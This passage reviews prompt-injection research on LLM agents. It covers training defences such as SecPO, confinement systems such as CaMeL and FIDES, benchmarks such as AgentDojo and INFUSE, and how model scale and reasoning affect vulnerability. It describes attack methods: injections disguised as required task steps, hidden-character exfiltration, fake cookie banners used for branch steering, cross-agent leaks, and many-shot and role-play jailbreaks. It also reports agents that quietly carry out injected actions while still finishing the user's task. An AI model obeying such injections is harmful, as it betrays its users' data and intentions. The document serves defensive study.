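Chen and colleagues blame Meta-SecAlign's failure partly on weak training attacks and partly on what the training aims for. Let the odds be the probability of the good response divided by that of the bad one. Preference training makes this quantity small:

−log σ(β × log(current odds ÷ reference odds))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) and β is a constant, here 0.1. The reference odds come from the original model, to stop training from changing it too much. In Meta-SecAlign, the original model reads the text with the injection in it. But the original model tends to obey injections, so this holds the new model close to the behaviour it is supposed to unlearn. SecPO, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, takes the reference odds from the original model reading the same text without the injection.

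Suppose the original model's odds are 1,000 without an injection and 0.1 with it, and training has raised the new model's odds on the injected text to 10. The older method compares 10 with 0.1, so the new odds are already a hundred times better than the reference. Because SecPO compares them with 1,000 instead, they are still a hundred times too low, and the push towards the good response is about 1.6 times as strong as under the older method. In general, SecPO pushes hardest on the injections that most affected the original model.

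Chen and colleagues combined SecPO with adversarial training, searching through 240 candidate injections for each training example. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search attack that had beaten Meta-SecAlign on 89.1% of texts succeeded on 29.2% after adversarial training alone and on 12.3% when SecPO was added. They then used the same injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested it on 80 AgentDojo tasks with the strongest search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of adaptive attacks. With up to 800 attempts per task, this search succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Utility on nine benchmarks barely changed. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, but this would hardly deter someone hoping to steal anything valuable.

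These are the best results so far for a method that accepts any text, and they are evidence that a model can learn to resist determined attackers, but they don't guarantee that it will. Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and according to a file in the project, the tests required extra code that used a weak hash function. The agent made the repair and also wrote the extra code.

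The performance tests also leave out an important class of tasks, in which the user wants the model to follow instructions in untrusted text. For example, people ask assistants to follow the installation steps in a project's documentation, or to do what a colleague's email asks. Chen and colleagues exclude these tasks from their definition of the problem, and regard following only those instructions that fit the user's request as an open research question. They assume that the software marks untrusted text for the model, and they train the model to respond as though instructions in that text weren't there. Their tests do include tasks in which an agent has to act on information it finds, such as replacing a pair of shoes if their rating is too low, and the trained model did as well on these as the original.

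## Experiments that limit what untrusted text can do

Even after the best training, an agent that reads an attacker's text and can act on it will sometimes do what the attacker wants. The alternative to relying on training is to let the model read anything but restrict what it can do as a result, much as browsers restrict JavaScript. Software outside the model decides which actions to allow, and it must base those decisions on information that an attacker's text can't change.

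Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposes using two models to build an assistant that can update a to-do list from a colleague's latest email without following an emailed instruction to delete the whole inbox. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers as named variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools by name without receiving their contents.

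Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this pattern into a system called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the guest list for a party to the address that the caterer gives in today's email. The planner sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this in simplified form:

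```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="caterer")
address = ask_reader("Where should the guest list go?", email, type=EmailAddress)
guests  = get_file("guest list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=guests)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line and stores each result with a label recording where the value came from and who may read it. The label on the reader's answer, for example, shows that it derives from the caterer's email. Before a tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes a policy as a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". TechSpot reports that the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action.

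Suppose the email contains an attacker's instruction to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. The planner never sees it. The program has no line that opens the bank statements, and nothing the reader returns can add one. This property, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, holds even if the instruction completely fools the reader.

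A cleverer injection makes the reader return the attacker's address instead of the caterer's. The program then runs as planned and sends the guest list to the attacker, unless a policy prevents it. A policy that allows files to go only to people who already have access to them, or to addresses the user typed, will block the attacker's address. It will also block the caterer's real one, because both came from the email. The software has to refuse both or ask the user, who may not know the caterer's address.

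### Six designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to confine an agent. In each, once the agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design deliberately leaves the agent unable to do some tasks.

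| Design | How it works | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any data | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | How the agent treats that document |
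| Dual model | A planner handles a reader's answers without seeing them | The content of the answers |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The action taken, but not the wording of the reply |

Fixing the list of tools in advance doesn't stop an injection from changing how the assistant uses them. If an assistant commits to using only "find" and "move" commands, an injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A program like CaMeL's can also fix what the assistant searches for and where it puts the results.

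### Tests on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about these designs comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of attacker goals, such as getting the user's security code by email. Each test pairs a task with a goal from the same environment and puts an injection somewhere the agent will look, such as an email or a web page. The original version had 629 pairs, and eight more attacker goals for the workspace have since raised this to 949.

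Ordinary code judges the results, because a model might follow the same injected instructions as the agent. The code inspects the environment afterwards, for example to see whether the agent transferred any money. The benchmark reports utility without attacks, utility under attack and the attack success rate.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested several simple defences with GPT-4o. Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request each increased utility when there was no attack, perhaps because they emphasised the request. A classifier that looked for injections raised so many false alarms that utility fell considerably. A tool filter limited the model to tools it had chosen before reading any untrusted text, and reduced the attack success rate from around half to 7.5%. It worked well because many of the tasks only required reading, while the attacks required sending or changing something.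 But in 17% of the pairs of task and attack, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it. The benchmark's attacks were fairly weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without help. CaMeL's design is therefore a stronger argument for it than this result.

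*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an undefended agent. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents cooperate, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Success fell even though they had documented the format of every tool's results, which the planner needs because it writes code to process results it can't see.

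### Labels and policies in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one step at a time. After each tool call, the software replaces the untrusted parts of the result with variable names but leaves the trusted parts visible to the planner, which can use them to choose the next step.

FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The two basic policies are that an action with consequences must not depend on untrusted data, and that information may go only to people allowed to read it. A developer can relax the first policy for some of an action's arguments, for instance by requiring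 a message's recipient to be trusted but not its text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none with the checks. The table shows utility when there are no attacks. Its last column gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

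| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Average utility, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, fell from about 82% for the ordinary agent to 52% for FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES without policy checks came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent, but the checks were what stopped the remaining attacks. With the checks on, o1 also raised utility in the travel environment from 41% to 68%.

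AgentDojo also gives credit for some tasks that an agent hasn't really done. Costa and colleagues classify every travel task as requiring the agent to process untrusted text, yet an agent that couldn't read any still scored 44%. It sometimes guessed correctly, some of the checks were too lenient, and in some tasks the right response was to do nothing.

### Where a recogniser can stand

Von Hippel and Miyazono proposed checking a model's output with a conventional parser, which in these systems could check the reader's answers and the arguments of tool calls. Developers can enforce a format with constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, software rules out any token that can't lead to a valid output. The finished answer then belongs to the chosen language no matter what the reader has read. The software is a recogniser in the LangSec sense, and for a yes-or-no answer its language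 has only two strings.

The format limits how much an attacker can convey. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. In Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, the reader chooses from 52 categories of bug, and that choice carries less than six bits. A 64-bit number could encode eight characters of text, and a long list of numbers could encode a whole instruction, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists. FIDES includes the format in a value's label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer, but not untrusted text, to influence an action.

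Suppose a user asks FIDES to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The reader first answers yes or no, which is all the planner sees. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date, time and participants into fixed fields, which go to the calendar tool without passing through the planner. An injection can create a false meeting or hide a real one, but it can't make the planner send an email.

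A valid value can still do harm. An attacker's bank account number is as well formed as a landlord's, and an invoice for the wrong amount still contains a valid amount. Dejector restricted SQL to a smaller language, and a developer can do the same here by accepting only accounts the user has paid before, though the user then has to approve each new payee. Free text is harder to restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an injection that makes a reader hide confidential information in an email reply using invisible characters. A grammar could exclude those characters, but it could not exclude false sentences written in ordinary ones.

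### Several agents working together

Confining each agent separately doesn't necessarily confine the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all used CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applications to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database containing an injection. A coordinating agent put a summary of them into a written request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its planner read the injection and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

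This violates LangSec's equivalence principle, because one agent sent the summary as data and another interpreted it as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by splitting each message into two parts. The written instruction can't depend on any tool's output, and anything derived from tool output is passed in variables that the receiving planner can't see. This change reduced the attack success rate on their version of AgentDojo from 0.2% to zero, but it lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average.

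### Agents that operate a computer

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen, click and type. Because the planner can't see the screen, it must plan in advance, with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

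An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The confined version succeeded on those tasks 28.4% of the time with one attempt per task. With five attempts, it succeeded at least once on 56.9% of them, and the paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance is based on this figure. Getting that performance in practice would require someone to identify the successful attempt. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the confined agent, since the undefended one would probably fail some of the 109 tasks if it tried them again.

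Checking tool arguments is also much less useful here. An instruction to click at certain coordinates is easy to recognise as valid, but the click could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out policies on data. They then attacked their own system by putting a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan had a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering, because the attacker selects a branch that the planner already wrote. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and using a second model as a check, but some attacks got past both.

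### Misleading content and unforeseeable tasks

An attacker can sometimes manipulate an agent without giving it an instruction. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, a false description of a hotel may be enough to change which one the agent recommends. Every step of the program can still be correct and every value valid, because the user wanted a hotel recommendation.

It isn't always clear whether such a case counts as an attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to control where data can go. TACIT achieves utility comparable to CaMeL's on AgentDojo. The only attack that succeeded against it was a recommendation for a rival hotel, planted in reviews of the hotel the user wanted to book. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the rival's name in the reply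 as a success for the attacker.

Confinement also works poorly for tasks that the planner can't foresee. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. Costa and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on what the agent reads. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, has more tasks of this kind. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it emphasises changing plans and helpful instructions from third parties. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* cites 0% utility for CaMeL on AgentDyn. It also presents a system that can plan in several rounds and that performed about as well as an undefended agent on AgentDojo. Much of CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo may therefore come from planning everything at the start rather than from confinement itself.

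### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide which data to trust, who may read it and what each tool may do with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies because any selection would have been arbitrary, so their figures don't reflect the tasks that policies would have blocked. Costa and colleagues used policies, but they labelled a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer protecting a real system can't do this because they don't know which fields future attacks will use.

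Policies that are each correct can also fail in combination. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, notes that CaMeL assumes correct policies and a trustworthy user request, and that attackers may be able to combine several permitted information flows or learn things indirectly. For example, if an agent books a specialist only when a medical report is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result, even though the agent never quoted the report. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak in FIDES because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outside action after the agent had read anything confidential.

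When a policy is too strict, the software can ask the user for permission. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions.

### Compared with restricting the input

A confined agent keeps many abilities that a fixed form removes. It can summarise a rambling email, translate it, or copy a remark about being in Lisbon into a calendar entry. But it can't let that remark change its plans in a way the planner didn't anticipate. If a colleague says a meeting will work only when Priya can come, the agent can tell the user, but it can check Priya's calendar only if the program already includes that step.

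The measured losses in task success don't show that either approach performs better overall. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes when it received only fixed values, and FIDES with policies lost slightly more than a third on AgentDojo. These experiments used different models and tasks, and Jacob and colleagues' agent combines the two approaches, since its reader sees the whole bug report. Better models should recover some of the successes lost to confinement by writing plans that cover more possibilities, but they can't make up for a form that has no field for what the sender needs to say.

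Neither approach suits a user who wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as the installation steps for software. If those steps aren't known in advance, the agent has to read them before it can decide what to do. A developer can run the installation in a sandbox to limit the damage, but inside it the agent's security still depends on the model's judgement about which instructions to follow.

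## Experiments comparing weaker and stronger models

If an agent's security depends on its model's judgement, one might expect stronger models to be harder to attack. Some experiments have found that they are, and others have found the opposite. One reason is that researchers use "capability" for at least five different things:

- parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network
- benchmark ability, or scores on tests of knowledge and task completion
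- instruction-following skill, or how reliably a model does what a text asks
- reasoning time, the amount of working a model writes before it answers
- context length, the amount of text a model takes in

These tend to increase together from one generation of models to the next, but they can also vary independently. A developer can let the same model reason for 100 tokens or for 16,000, and two models of the same size can have had very different training.

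### Obeying an attack and carrying it out

An injection attack on an agent succeeds only if the model obeys the injected instruction and then manages to carry it out, so the attack success rate is the probability that the model obeys multiplied by the probability that it completes an instruction it has obeyed. Suppose a weak model obeys 60% of injections and completes 30% of those, for an attack success rate of 18%. A strong model that obeys 20% and completes 90% of those has the same rate, even though it obeys injections only a third as often. If the weak model became better at coding without any change in its judgement, and so also completed 90% of the injections it obeyed, its attack success rate would triple to 54%.

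Debenedetti and colleagues first compared models on AgentDojo, their simulated office, bank and travel agency, in 2024. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, but weak models often failed to achieve the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

A recent benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), lets us roughly separate the two factors. The researchers gave 19 models 40 command-line software tasks and hid 56 kinds of attack in files, terminal output and other places the agents would look. For each run, a judge model decided whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, even partially, and ordinary software separately checked for concrete results, such as a modified credential. The table shows some results for agents with no defence.

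| Model | Injection influenced the agent | Software found the attacker's result | Harmless tasks completed, without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% |

The small Llama model is slightly more vulnerable than GPT-5 by the judge's measure, but GPT-5 is much more vulnerable by the software's measure, probably because it more often completes the actions it begins. Neither measure is exact. In a sample weighted towards disputed runs, the judge missed 24 of the 60 cases in which people thought the agent had complied. The software sometimes flagged actions the agent would have taken anyway. Both kinds of error could explain why GPT-5.4 has a higher figure in the second column than in the first.

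A third factor is whether the agent encounters the injection at all. An agent that gets stuck on its first command may never open the file containing the attacker's text.

### Parameter count

The claim that larger models are easier to hijack goes back to the first experiments on prompt injection. In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) describe tests they ran in 2022 on GPT-3, which came in four sizes. They write that the largest, Davinci (175 billion parameters), appeared four times as vulnerable as the smallest, Ada (350 million).

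Their tables don't support this. Attacks that told the model to abandon its task and print a phrase succeeded 26% of the time on Ada, the smallest model, 31% on Babbage, 18% on Curie and 24% on Davinci, the largest. A second kind of attack, which tried to extract the developer's prompt, succeeded less than 3% of the time on Ada and never on Davinci. The first kind did succeed less often on the older GPT-2 (8%) than on Davinci, but those two models differ in much more than size.

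Early evidence also came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks at which larger models do worse. One of the winners was a prompt-injection task.

The strongest recent evidence for this view comes from document ranking, in which a search engine asks a model which documents best answer a query. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a query and two passages and recorded which passage each model preferred. They added an injection to the other passage and counted the attack as successful if the model switched to it. One kind of injection ordered the model to choose that passage, and another redefined relevance so that the passage would count as more relevant.

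| Model | Success of a direct order | Success of redefining relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 99.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |

In the Gemma-3 family, vulnerability mostly rises with model size. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model is the most vulnerable to direct orders, and the values in the other column vary irregularly with size.

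The smallest Gemma model's low ability could also be mistaken for security. Yin and colleagues measured ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple keyword search scored 0.51, and this model reduced the score to 0.23 when it reordered the results. Attacks made almost no further difference because the ranking was already so poor. The other three Gemma models ranked documents well, scoring between 0.67 and 0.72, so low ability doesn't explain why direct orders succeeded in 61% of attempts against the 4B model and 99% against the 27B model.

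However, which of the two largest Gemma models is easier to hijack varies from test to test. When they ranked passages, the 27B model was slightly easier to hijack than the 12B one with a direct order, but clearly harder by redefining relevance. It was also harder to hijack at a command line in INFUSE, where the judge counted 13.8% of attacks as successful against it and 18.7% against the 12B model. So even within one family, an experiment with a single task or kind of attack can't establish whether larger models are harder to hijack.

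Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, mainly studied where in a network the difference between instructions and data affects the model's next action, but they also compared five sizes of Qwen-2.5 on 480 attacked prompts. Attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters, 37.5% at 1.5 billion, 37.1% at 3 billion, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The final drop is small enough to be chance, and they compressed the largest model's weights to four bits each to fit it on their hardware, which may have changed its behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B is almost the same size as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both completed every harmless task, but attacks on Llama succeeded only 27.1% of the time. This 20-point gap is larger than the range across the Qwen sizes, which suggests that training mattered more than size.

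Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested a much wider range of model sizes. They used ten Pythia models, which share a design and training data but range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email was spam, and attacked it by adding a few tokens chosen by a search program. They counted only examples the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a model wouldn't look vulnerable just because it was bad at the task.

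The effect of size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time on the smallest model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the models compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for the newer Qwen2.5 family were even less clear. These classifiers output only yes or no and can't carry out orders, so the experiments measured how easily the models were fooled rather than whether they obeyed. The results are still the best evidence that size alone doesn't reliably make a model more or less robust.

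### Benchmark ability

Buyers usually choose a model by its test scores, so they may care more about those than about size. In INFUSE, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, was only −0.28. Models with higher scores were slightly less vulnerable on average, but scores accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attack success. The plot of these results shows 16 models and omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With 16 models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about three times in ten.

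Among the OpenAI models in INFUSE, ability was a poor guide to vulnerability. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than both the smaller, weaker GPT-5-Nano and the newer GPT-5.4, which completed just as many tasks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a prerequisite for its task and carried it out along with the user's work. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would usually have noticed nothing. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 about half as often as against GPT-5 according to the judge, and about three-quarters as often according to the software.

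These rankings may not apply to other software. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but this is not evidence of robustness because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that browse the web, using 630 combinations of task and injection on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and Amazon. It counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent clicks on the attacker's button or link, which makes it easier for an attack to succeed.

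| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |

Across all six models, the correlation between the two columns is almost exactly zero. Without Llama 4 Maverick, it is about −0.7, meaning that more able models tend to be harder to attack. Maverick seems robust, but it could complete only about a fifth of its ordinary tasks, so it may not have got as far as clicking. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference shows how much a single weak model can affect the correlation.

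Korgul and colleagues also checked whether attacks that worked on one model worked on the others. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5 succeeded in an average of 82.5% of attempts against the other models, compared with 39.1% for attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones.

Much of this asymmetry comes from the number of attacks that worked on each model. About 270 of the 630 attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only about 80 worked on GPT-5, so at most 30% of DeepSeek-R1's could transfer to GPT-5. Averaged over all five targets, the highest possible transfer rate for DeepSeek-R1's attacks is about 50%. For GPT-5's it is 100%, because every other model was vulnerable to more attacks. Relative to these limits, the two sets of attacks transferred about equally well. An attacker who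 wants an injection to work on many agents should still develop it against the most robust one.

Jailbreak experiments show the clearest relationship between ability and security. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used models to attack other models in over 600 pairings. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. Each attacker then tried to get its target to answer 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, using techniques such as role play and emotional appeals. On average, models with higher MMLU-Pro scores were better attackers and were harder to jailbreak, and attack success fell quickly once the target outscored the attacker.

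Panfilov and colleagues describe the relationship using log-odds. If a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

gap = log(a ÷ (1 − a)) − log(t ÷ (1 − t))

and for the typical target in their data, the log-odds of a successful attack are 1.73 × gap − 0.79. An attacker that scores 60% should therefore succeed about 65% of the time against a target that scores 40%. If the two have equal scores, the attacker should succeed about 31% of the time, and if the scores are reversed, about 10%.

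If this is right, a model's security depends on who is attacking it, and an unchanged model becomes less secure as better attacking models become available. Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. But the forecast represents a person by a fixed exam score of 89.8%, even though people can learn from earlier attacks and use strong models to help them.

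Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which also made some of the models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models lost this advantage. The exception matters because developers have improved both ability and safety training over time, so a comparison across released models can't easily show which one made the newer models harder to jailbreak.

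### Instruction-following skill

Sandoval and colleagues argue that a model has to be "smart enough" to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can hijack it with an injected command. They noticed that GPT-2 tended to write something related to the command without carrying it out. A model that can only translate will translate an injected command instead of obeying it. The same reasoning led Piet and colleagues to train a separate model for each task.

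The document rankers offer some support. On average, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded against Flan-T5, an older type of model, and attacks barely changed the quality of its rankings. Unlike the smallest Gemma model, it ranked documents well, scoring 0.66 in its smaller version and 0.69 in its larger one. But it could follow a narrower range of instructions, and when Yin and colleagues asked it for a ranked list instead of a single choice, it never produced a valid one. They attribute its resistance mainly to its architecture, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Since Flan-T5 differs from the other models in both architecture and training, the experiment can't show whether its limited instruction-following protected it.

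A model's skill at following instructions can also help the defender. In INFUSE, the simplest defence was to put the user's request in brackets, tell the model to follow only the bracketed text, and repeat the rule after every command. On tasks chosen because attacks on them often worked, this reduced average attack success across five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Attack success fell most, by 68.6 percentage points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had been the most vulnerable model in the benchmark. That model also completed more of its users' tasks with the defence, although Gemma-3 12B completed fewer. The attackers didn't adapt to the new rule, so the reduction is probably an overestimate.

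"Instruction-following skill" covers both carrying out instructions and giving priority to those from the right person. In Rashidi's tests of prompt templates, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed nearly every injected command and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none, but it would be odd to conclude that Claude was worse at following instructions. Developers can train the two abilities separately to some extent, and none of these experiments varies one while keeping the rest of a model's training the same.

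### Reasoning time

Reasoning time is easier to study because researchers can vary it without changing the model's weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied reasoning time in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked section of attacker-controlled text. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that also contained commands to output a particular word.

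More reasoning generally made these attacks less successful, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against them, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. In a few cases, a little extra reasoning made attacks more successful before further reasoning made them less so. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes needs a minimum amount of computation to do what the attacker wants, which is the obey-and-execute problem within a single model. For instance, multiplying an answer by seven takes more work than printing 42.

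Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information than in the arithmetic tests, where the model only had to apply an unambiguous rule. An automated attacker could often word a harmful request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and extra reasoning can't supply a rule that the developer hasn't managed to state. Zaremba and colleagues say that safety also requires the ability to separate the parts of a context, such as data and instructions, but their work doesn't address this. LangSec assigns that task to a recogniser.

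Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a group mainly at Princeton and NVIDIA, reported what looks like the opposite result in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They tested 12 open reasoning models and controlled how long each one reasoned. If a model reached the limit, the software made it answer at once. If a model was about to stop early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

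Wu and colleagues confirmed OpenAI's finding when they judged only the final answer. They used the SEP benchmark, which adds a small extra task to the data, and told the models not to follow instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the extra task about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret key rose from around 60% to 80%. Extra reasoning made little difference for harmful requests.

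The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for the attacker's content anywhere in the reasoning. By this measure, another model, R1-Qwen-14B, resisted about 90% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and fewer than 20% with 16,000. They explain that every extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk builds up as it does with repeated attacks. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the total risk would be about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

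The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they count different things as failures. By the second measure, a model fails if it works through an injected request in its reasoning, even if it leaves the request out of its answer. This may be harmless if the attacker only wanted to change the answer, but it is a leak if the reasoning contains a secret key and the attacker can read that reasoning. Hidden reasoning can also be dangerous if the model calls tools while it reasons, since an injected request could then cause an action before there is any answer to check. Wu and colleagues built a small demonstration of this. Longer reasoning is therefore likely to help an agent only if the software stops the agent from acting on thoughts it would later reject.

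### Context length

A longer context window lets attackers use longer prompts. Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that filling a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests can make the model comply with the next one, an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. According to Panfilov and colleagues, its success follows a power law in the number of examples. Howe and colleagues add that attacks of this kind often work better on larger models with longer context windows.

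It isn't clear whether length itself is the problem. Howe and colleagues point out that the attack might work because there are more bad examples or because models built for long contexts are more susceptible. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving several models the same number of examples and filling the remaining space with harmless text. Zaremba and colleagues varied the length of many-shot attacks against o1-mini in the arithmetic tests, and more reasoning again tended to make the attacks less successful. Long attacks may therefore threaten a model less when it reasons for longer, at least if the rule it has to apply is clear.

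Longer text from a legitimate source may have the opposite effect by diluting an injection. In the ranking experiments, attacks worked best on a collection whose documents averaged 50 words, and better on one averaging 161 words than on one averaging 292. But a collection averaging 214 words had a lower attack success rate than the one averaging 292, so length can't be the whole explanation.

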